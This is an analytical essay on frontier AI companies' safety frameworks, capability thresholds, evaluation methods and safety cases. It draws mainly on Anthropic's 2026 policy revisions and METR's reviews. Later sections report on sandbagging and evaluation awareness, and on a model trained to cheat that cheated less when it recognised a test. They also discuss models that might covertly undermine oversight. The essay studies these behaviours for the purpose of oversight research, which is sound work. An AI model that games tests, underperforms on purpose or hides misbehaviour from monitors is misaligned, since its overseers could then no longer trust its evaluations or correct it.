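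All five companies describe what triggers a response and what that response is. But none states the probability of harm it will accept, so none can show that its safeguards keep risk within an accepted limit.

Some safeguard thresholds are also worded in a way that outsiders can test more easily than others. "Sufficiently minimize" depends entirely on what OpenAI considers sufficient. Amazon's framework gives the example of preventing malicious actors from reliably eliciting the dangerous capability. "Reliably" is still vague, but independent testers could try to elicit the capability and publish how often they succeeded.

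Meta was clearest about consequences. It also rated a model's risk according to how it planned to release the model, so the same model might be acceptable behind a controlled service and unacceptable as a free download. Thresholds based only on capability miss this difference. But when Meta judged whether an outcome was new, it counted other companies' frontier models among the existing tools, so a competitor's careless release could remove a danger from Meta's list.

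Google DeepMind was less definite about what would happen if its safeguards fell short. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the company made its adoption of the protocols partly dependent on other organisations adopting similar ones, and described some of its measures as recommendations for the industry.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that such a team would be unlikely to reliably get around the safeguards or steal the model. It thinks this would probably require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against less capable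 attackers, applied to more kinds of request, and policy advice to governments on detecting such threats.

This separation makes Anthropic's document unusually candid. It also means that Anthropic commits to a lower safeguard threshold than the one it believes would contain the risk.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

A threshold can also change as models approach it. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. It worries about this capability because rapid progress in AI could bring on all the other dangers before anyone has built safeguards against them.

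| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two separate levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, which Anthropic now specifies as a doubling of progress in overall AI capabilities |
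| July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that AI plausibly helped to cause |

The entry-level test became hard to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not met it, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company's evidence included a survey of its own staff. Two weeks later, it published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer contained the test.

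In the new wording, a doubling could mean either that AI made researchers twice as productive or that AI capabilities improved twice as fast. In April Anthropic explained that it meant the second.

These are very different amounts of help. Anthropic's own illustration starts with a year in which computing power grows threefold and the efficiency of algorithms also grows threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means achieving two such years in one:

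9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of improvement in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a personal post by a METR employee, takes the next step. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster does not speed up discovery by the same amount. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

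3² = 9

On these assumptions, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates the required speedup at about four to nine times, and more once the easier discoveries have been made. In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the overall pace by about 20%. A reader who understood the February threshold in terms of productivity would therefore have expected Anthropic to reach it much sooner.

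The July version adds several conditions to the doubling. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

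Anthropic also explicitly excluded the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace but AI tools keep it constant, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, yet the threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that the two forces might continue to cancel out, whereas it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but AI would already be doing a great deal of the research in that situation, and progress could accelerate with little warning if the slowdown ended.

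### A threshold met on expectation

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the amendment with earlier versions of the prospectus. In October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", and specified that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

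The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the system card statement is about a single model and the other is about the company's trajectory.

Anthropic's policy allows for this, since the threshold applies when the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" the doubling. The argument for acting on expectation is strong because, as Anthropic told investors, much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time test scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind those models is over, and a company that waited for the scores would strengthen its safeguards too late. An expectation-based threshold therefore provides a kind of safety margin, which matters for a company that has already missed one acceleration.

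Outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecast behind it. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Readers could at least compare an observed doubling with past data, but here they cannot tell what finding would show that Anthropic had been wrong, or whether it should have made the same determination months earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on access to private data, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed it by early November.

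Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. For this threshold, its policy lists plans for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic tests of its models' alignment, better internal testing of safeguards, and externally reviewed reports on all of these. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its goal for internal testing in October 2026, after comparing an automated system for finding jailbreaks with the results of its public bounties.

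Anthropic has two further duties concerning "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross this threshold. If it has such a model, it must obtain external review of any heavily redacted risk reports. If it has or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

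When a threshold is met through forecasts about unnamed models, it is unclear whether these duties have begun. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. It also plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It would have been better to settle the consequences before the threshold was near.

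### Correction or weakening?

Anthropic's revisions to the threshold's wording look mostly like corrections. Automating entry-level work was a poor measure of the danger, because a company could replace its junior researchers without progressing much faster, and rapid progress wouldn't require replacing them. The April clarification removed a real ambiguity. A company that only wanted to avoid crossing its threshold would probably not have let its own expectations count toward crossing it.

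But the revisions also raised the threshold. A model that could do all of an entry-level researcher's work without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed the 2025 threshold but would not cross the current one. Anthropic dropped the lower test just as it was becoming hard to pass, which is when outsiders have most reason to be suspicious. The practical loss was smaller than it might seem. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, and it now analyses those risks in its regular reports anyway.

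A revision made its threshold for novel weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In February 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, a model has had to substitute for scarce human expertise to meet it, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

Crossing a threshold now has weaker consequences than it once did. GovAI explains that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 removed that unilateral commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes this as abandoning a promise not to proceed when it would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the promise and advocated the change, argues that such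 specific commitments were a mistake and that public goals work better.

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz could both be right, he about policy and Mowshowitz about trust. If a company can drop a commitment once it becomes hard to keep, readers should give less weight to its remaining commitments, even if the change was a good one. Anthropic publishes every version with a list of changes, so outsiders can at least see what it altered. It could make revisions easier to judge by applying the old and new thresholds side by side for a time and publishing both results. Readers could then see how much a revision mattered if a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

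### Judging a model by the risk it adds

Anthropic justified the change in version 3.0 by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers' models together. If one careful company stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies determine the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. On this view, a developer should judge its own model by marginal risk.

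If anyone can download a model that gives detailed help with an attack, keeping an equally capable one behind a monitored service does very little to prevent attacks. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that a fixed historical standard can become outdated as threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

The main objection is what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, and every developer follows a rule that a new model may raise the existing risk by no more than 10%. Each release passes. After ten releases, the risk is:

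0.001 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.0026

The total has risen to 2.6 times its original level, though no developer has broken the rule. If the developers had agreed on a fixed ceiling of two in a thousand, the eighth release would have exceeded it. The rule also allows the least careful developer to lower the standard for everyone else, because each dangerous release makes the next one look less significant.

Anthropic feared that if a careful developer paused, careless ones would overtake it, but it conceded in both February and July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen. Any of its competitors could make the same argument, and if they all did, each would have a reason to continue rather than stop first.

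Developers have tried to limit the problem. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and "rigorously confirm" that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase. The first two conditions are useful because outsiders can at least partly check them. The third may not prevent risk creep, because each developer in the example could describe the risk its release adds as not meaningful. OpenAI could strengthen this condition by measuring the increase in risk from a fixed date.

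Anthropic's earlier policy contained a similar exception, so its 2026 rewrite extended an existing idea. The current version also includes commitments meant to raise standards. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying its own models if necessary. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay its models.

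These commitments depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. It has to match all their safeguards only if it has strong evidence that those safeguards are good, and it has to slow down on its own only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell. It promises to use its best judgment in those cases and may still choose to pause, but neither commitment requires it to. Companies that want marginal-risk arguments to keep standards high would therefore have to show each other, or a regulator, how well their safeguards work.

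## Evidence about what a model can do

A capability threshold is useful only if the developer can tell whether its model has crossed it. Developers use six main kinds of evidence, and each leaves an important question unanswered.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a fixed set of questions or short problems | How the model's knowledge compares with that of other models or human experts | Whether a person could act on the answers |
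| Agent tasks: the model works alone, with tools such as a code editor | How large a job the model can finish without help | How it handles jobs with no clear definition of success |
| Expert red-teaming: specialists try to get dangerous help from the model | That the model can give such help, if they succeed | Whether someone else would succeed where they failed |
| Uplift trial: people attempt a task with or without the model, assigned at random | Whether access to the model makes people better at the task | Small effects, other kinds of people and later models |
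| Staff survey | What people who use the model every day think of it | Whether they are right |
| Data from real use | What the model has done outside tests | Anything that nobody noticed or reported |

A benchmark score means little without a suitable comparison. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the scores of human experts. Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

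For agent tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a measure called the time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts how likely the model is to succeed at tasks of different lengths. In simplified form:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If β were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 92% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The 12 hours refer to how long a task takes a human expert, not to how long the model can keep working.

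Most such tasks have answers that a computer can check, so results may overstate what models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and included more open-ended work. Models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

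*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in benchmarks for AI research, which mostly test software engineering and seldom test the ability to choose what to study. It recommends that companies also track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ, and how much they spend on computing compared with staff. None of these measures is reliable alone, but they have different weaknesses, so a developer can be more confident when several agree.

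### Three reasons a test can miss what a model can do

A test is saturated when models score so close to its practical maximum that better models no longer score noticeably higher. That maximum can be well below 100% if some questions are faulty or ambiguous. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's developer, SecureBio, required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

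Saturation also makes estimates less precise. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of agent tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even so, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the following month, was very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

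Weak elicitation means that testers fail to bring out the model's best performance, so the score understates its ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests, illustrates this with an invented model. The model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and work through a problem. It scores 63.7% when it also has more computing time and the best of five attempts is counted. If the developer had decided that any score below 60% ruled out a dangerous capability, the first two scores would rule it out and the third would not.

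Safeguards can lower a score too. A model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens gets no marks, but an attacker might later get past the refusal. Developers therefore often test a version without safeguards. That version is sometimes weaker, because the training that removes refusals can damage other abilities. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

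Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the results understate how often it misbehaves. It may also perform badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging, so the results understate its ability. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as having an "especially high" level of verbalised evaluation awareness, meaning that it often said it might be in a test. Counting such remarks gives a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, since it could do so without mentioning it.

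These problems mostly make a model look weaker or safer than it is, so they matter mainly when a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A developer that reports this has to address all three.

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. If its training data included the test questions, it may have memorised the answers. Human experts who are rushed or poorly paid may also set a low standard for the model to beat.

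### The February 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic encountered saturation when it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. It focused on AI research and argued that the model could not replace even an entry-level researcher, which was Anthropic's threshold at the time, and was therefore far from automating all the company's research. On this basis, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe "very low".

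The evidence from tests was mixed:

- On the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the model solved about 21 of 45 on average.
- On one internal set of AI research tasks, it reached or nearly reached the maximum on most tasks.
- On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 below which Anthropic would have ruled out entry-level ability.
- The company's plots of model improvement suggested steady progress over the previous year, but Anthropic had low confidence in them.

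Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, above the cut-off, so Anthropic could no longer use that test to show that the model wasn't as good as an entry-level researcher. The score didn't show that it was as good as one, either. The person who designed the test set the cut-off by judgement, and Anthropic gave no margin of error for the score, so the model may not really have been above the cut-off.

The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

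METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that the answers were less clear, because five of the 16 people had initially chosen something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted the five again and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never answered the question directly, so the accurate result was that 15 people thought, after the follow-up, that the model probably fell short, and one gave no usable answer. In its original review, METR objected to Anthropic's miscount, and it wrote an updated version on the assumption that Anthropic would correct it.

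The lowest option was a bigger problem. It read "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 had thought the chance was 30%, Anthropic would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely". Yet a 30% chance would have undermined Anthropic's argument, which depended on the model being unable to replace junior researchers. It would not have meant a 30% chance of catastrophe, since a model with that ability might still do no harm.

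METR also found several features of the survey that could have pushed the answers towards low risk. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so anyone who had ticked "unlikely" by mistake had no chance to reconsider. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The table containing the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered these issues minor and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it followed up with, although METR saw only summaries of those conversations.

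Sixteen is also a small sample. If Anthropic had chosen 16 employees at random and all had said "unlikely", up to about 17% of the whole staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would narrow this range, but it would measure only what employees believe. METR doubted that those beliefs were well calibrated, because its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of people's judgements about how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that staff could predict the best performance of a model they had barely used.

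METR found that Anthropic's argument did not consider acceleration short of full automation, and the survey was also relevant to this gap. Respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Under Cotra's simple model, a gain of that size would speed up overall progress only modestly, but Anthropic did not make that argument.

### Why METR accepted the conclusion

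METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of science.

Some of the evidence that persuaded METR came from months of use after Anthropic released the model, so it can help confirm that the release was safe but could not have justified the decision to release. The lack of reports is also less reassuring about AI research inside companies than about other science. Scientists who had automated their field would probably want to publish the result, whereas a company that had automated its own AI research might have good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

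Anthropic privately gave METR better evidence than it published: an analysis of how staff used the model, results from an index of its capabilities and examples of its mistakes. METR lowered its estimate of the risk after seeing this material, but still needed outside evidence to establish the conclusion. Publishing the examples of mistakes would have been particularly useful, because other readers could have judged whether a competent junior researcher would make them.

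METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording, a lowest option such as "<1% chance", and details of how long each person had used the model. These changes would take little effort. Anthropic could also decide beforehand how many worrying answers would count against its conclusion. If it had set that number at three, for example, it would have had to look for better evidence after the five initial worrying answers, regardless of what those respondents said later.

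METR also suggested measures that might reveal a change earlier, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and research spending. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is consistent with the February conclusion, which concerned an earlier model. Even with access to internal data, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

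### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, the hardest question is whether a model that does well in written tests can help an inexperienced person in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

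Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Using harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the trial began.

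The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so those classifiers cannot explain a poor result.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Experts' and skilled forecasters' prediction for this | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
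| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main measure, the AI group did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells. The difference on that task narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance among everyone in the trial, but met it among regular attenders. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

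AI users got further through the procedures even where they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. They also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned, but it suggests a modest benefit.

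So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a meaningful effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the change. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

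The forecasts show that expert estimates of uplift can be too high. Experts and forecasters expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and they overestimated how well people would do even without it. A risk model based on their estimates would have exaggerated how much these AI models helped novices. The result provides little evidence about better-prepared attackers, who can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next.

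### What the trial says about later models

The models in the trial included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Newer models have since replaced them all, so whether the result still applies depends on why AI helped so little. Hong and colleagues found several possible reasons in the records of what participants did.

One reason was that the models frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials when participants were assembling DNA. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the other group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Better models could remove this obstacle, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems designed for biology already make far fewer such errors.

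Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not measurably better at growing cells. If participants lacked skill in using the models, a four-hour training course before the trial had not fixed that. Lack of skill may become less of an obstacle as people become more familiar with AI.

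Hands-on skill may be harder for a model to provide. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Improving a model's written answers may therefore not help much with these techniques, but a model that watches through a camera and corrects mistakes might.

A developer therefore can't cite the trial as evidence that a model from late 2026 gives novices little help. The result is more useful as a rough minimum, since newer models are unlikely to help less than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which make a real attack harder, so its completion rates don't measure how many novices could make a weapon.

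Developers could update the result without waiting for another trial by giving new models the questions that the old ones got wrong. If a new model answered them correctly, one of the main explanations for the null result would no longer apply. A full repeat would be more convincing but expensive, because researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the same low starting point.

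### What a test report must disclose

Readers could find the weaknesses in the laboratory trial because Hong and colleagues described them. Developers' reports often leave out such details. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts in drawing up the STREAM standard, which specifies what an outsider needs to know about chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the developer should disclose | What a reader can then judge |
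|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, a sample question, and the scores that would rule a capability in or out | Whether the test bears on the danger |
| Construction and grading | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answers, and how the developer checked the grading | Whether the score is reliable |
| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits | Whether the model could have done better |
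| Performance | Average or best scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions | Whether a difference is just noise |
| Comparison | Who the human experts were, how they scored, and how much time and help they had | What the score means in human terms |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected improvements, time for review, and internal disagreements | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |

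A test score can mislead if it is reported without a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the developer repeated the test with similar questions, the 95% range would be about 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87% might be no better.

STREAM requires all this information in one document. The standard does not cover surveys, but Anthropic's survey shows why this matters. Anthropic mentioned the five initial dissenters in the system card for Opus 4.6, but its summary in the risk report said only that no participant thought the model met the threshold. Someone who read only that summary would have thought the staff had agreed from the start.

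Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that 16 of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report, so developers could improve a lot by copying one another. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what result would have changed the conclusion. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the results show what developers disclosed unprompted rather than how well they follow the standard.

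STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion and still have a bad test or a dangerous model. Most criteria take a few sentences to satisfy, so a company that has done the work needs little extra effort to meet them. Stating in advance what would change the conclusion is harder, because it can force a company to act on a result it dislikes. McCaslin and colleagues recommend registering these conditions publicly or with a trusted outsider before testing begins.

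Some details, such as questions about how to make a pathogen more harmful, are too dangerous to publish. STREAM allows a developer to withhold them if it shares them with an independent body and includes that body's statement in the report. ISED advises against publishing whole sets of test questions, because later models may train on them. A developer can still publish a redacted example and explain how experts wrote and checked the other questions.

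## Arguing that safeguards leave little risk

Once tests show that a model has a dangerous capability, or can no longer rule it out, the developer needs another reason to believe the model is safe to use. The developer can present that reason as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim.

### How a safety case works

A safety case has a top claim, which sub-claims support. Evidence supports each sub-claim, and the whole argument depends on assumptions that the developer should state. For a model that could help the criminals in the hospital example, an invented safety case might look like this:

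- Top claim: offering the model through a monitored service will not noticeably raise the chance that criminals shut down a hospital chain.
- Sub-claim: filters block nearly all requests for help with a break-in. Evidence: hired testers got useful help in 3 of 1,000 attempts.
- Sub-claim: staff ban persistent attackers before they can finish. Evidence: in drills, staff closed every account within a day, and an attack takes at least a week.
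- Assumption: every request passes through the filters.

A critic can dispute the evidence, for instance by arguing that the testers were less skilled than real criminals. A critic can also accept both sub-claims but deny that they establish the top claim, since a single useful answer might be enough to cause harm. The assumption is easiest to overlook because the developer has offered no evidence for it.

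If the model were weaker, the developer could argue from inability instead of safeguards, by showing that the model can't give useful help with a break-in even when testers remove its safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) outlines an inability argument about cyberattacks. Inability is the simplest basis for a safety case because nobody has to trust the safeguards, but the argument stops working once a model is capable enough to give that help.

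A developer can also argue from a model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave when it has the ability and the opportunity to do harm. This argument matters most for misalignment, where the model itself is the threat. The evidence comes from watching the model in tests and in ordinary use, so the argument is weak if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

### Why a safety case still needs a risk model

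Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case can't replace a risk model because it isn't meant to produce a comprehensive set of scenarios or estimate how likely and severe each one is. Someone writing a safety case starts from the conclusion and looks for whatever is needed to support it, while an analyst building a risk model starts from a hazard and asks what could happen. The hospital safety case could be sound and still not cover criminals who use the model to attack a water company.

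Touzet and colleagues want risk models to feed safety cases. The risk model would supply the scenarios that the safety case has to address and show which steps contribute most to the risk, so that the developer gathers the strongest evidence about those steps. The safety case should also inform the risk model. If a developer discovers that some requests bypass its filters, it has to correct the safety case and raise the probability that the risk model assigns to bypassing them.

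### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has the structure of a safety case. It covers two models, Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic considers a model's processing misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's published principles for its models.

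Most of the chapter concerns misalignment that arises by accident and does harm through one of the eight pathways on Anthropic's list. Anthropic separates misalignment it has reason to think exists from severe misalignment it doesn't know about. It then divides the unknown part into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each of the resulting categories:

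*risk* = *chance that it exists* × *expected harm if it exists* × *share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

Anthropic fills in most of these factors with words.

| Misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it exists | Share that safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
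| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, when combined with the harm (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

The argument combines all three bases for a safety case. Claims 2 to 4 are mostly about the models' dispositions, and Claims 5 and 6 are about safeguards. Claim 1, which is about inability, doesn't appear in the table, but most of the other claims depend on it.

### Could the models hide misbehaviour?

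Claim 1 is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it relies on. Its evidence is that the models do badly in tests of skills they would need for this, such as reasoning without writing the reasoning down. If the models can't hide misbehaviour, the fact that Anthropic hasn't seen any severe misalignment is good evidence that there is little of it.

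Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but points out that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Anthropic lists as a limitation that it may have underestimated these capabilities, and accepts that many of its other claims would then fail.

Claim 3 shows how much depends on this. Anthropic concludes that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", although none of its four lines of evidence is that strong alone. It considers such misalignment:

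- unlikely, given its experience with earlier models
- somewhat unlikely, given experiments in which it designed training to produce misbehaviour
- somewhat unlikely, given how it trained these particular models
- unlikely, given its assessment of how they behave.

Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are severely misaligned, and four independent checks each miss half of the misaligned ones. About six misaligned models would pass all four checks (100 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 6), along with the 900 sound ones, so a model that passed would have less than a 1% chance of being misaligned.

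But if 10 of the 100 could evade every check, about 16 would pass (10 + 90 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 16). Better checks of the same kind might catch the other 90, but these 10 would still pass. Anthropic's four lines of evidence are probably not independent, because a model that could hide its misalignment well would undermine several of them at once.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, as an experiment, to get high scores by any means, including cheating. On impossible coding tasks, this model cheated significantly less when the task was presented as a test for cheating. A developer who relied on such a test would have underestimated how often the model cheats. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was holding back because the test called for it, so anyone who read the reasoning would have found out, as Claim 1 would lead one to expect.

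The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations leaked into the training data. This also weakens the behavioural assessment, because a model that has trained on a test may have learned to pass it without becoming any safer. An instance of Mythos 5 raised the problem when Anthropic had it review a draft of the chapter. Anthropic published its criticisms and called them fair.

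METR (2026) had already raised evaluation awareness as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

### How much harm would misalignment do?

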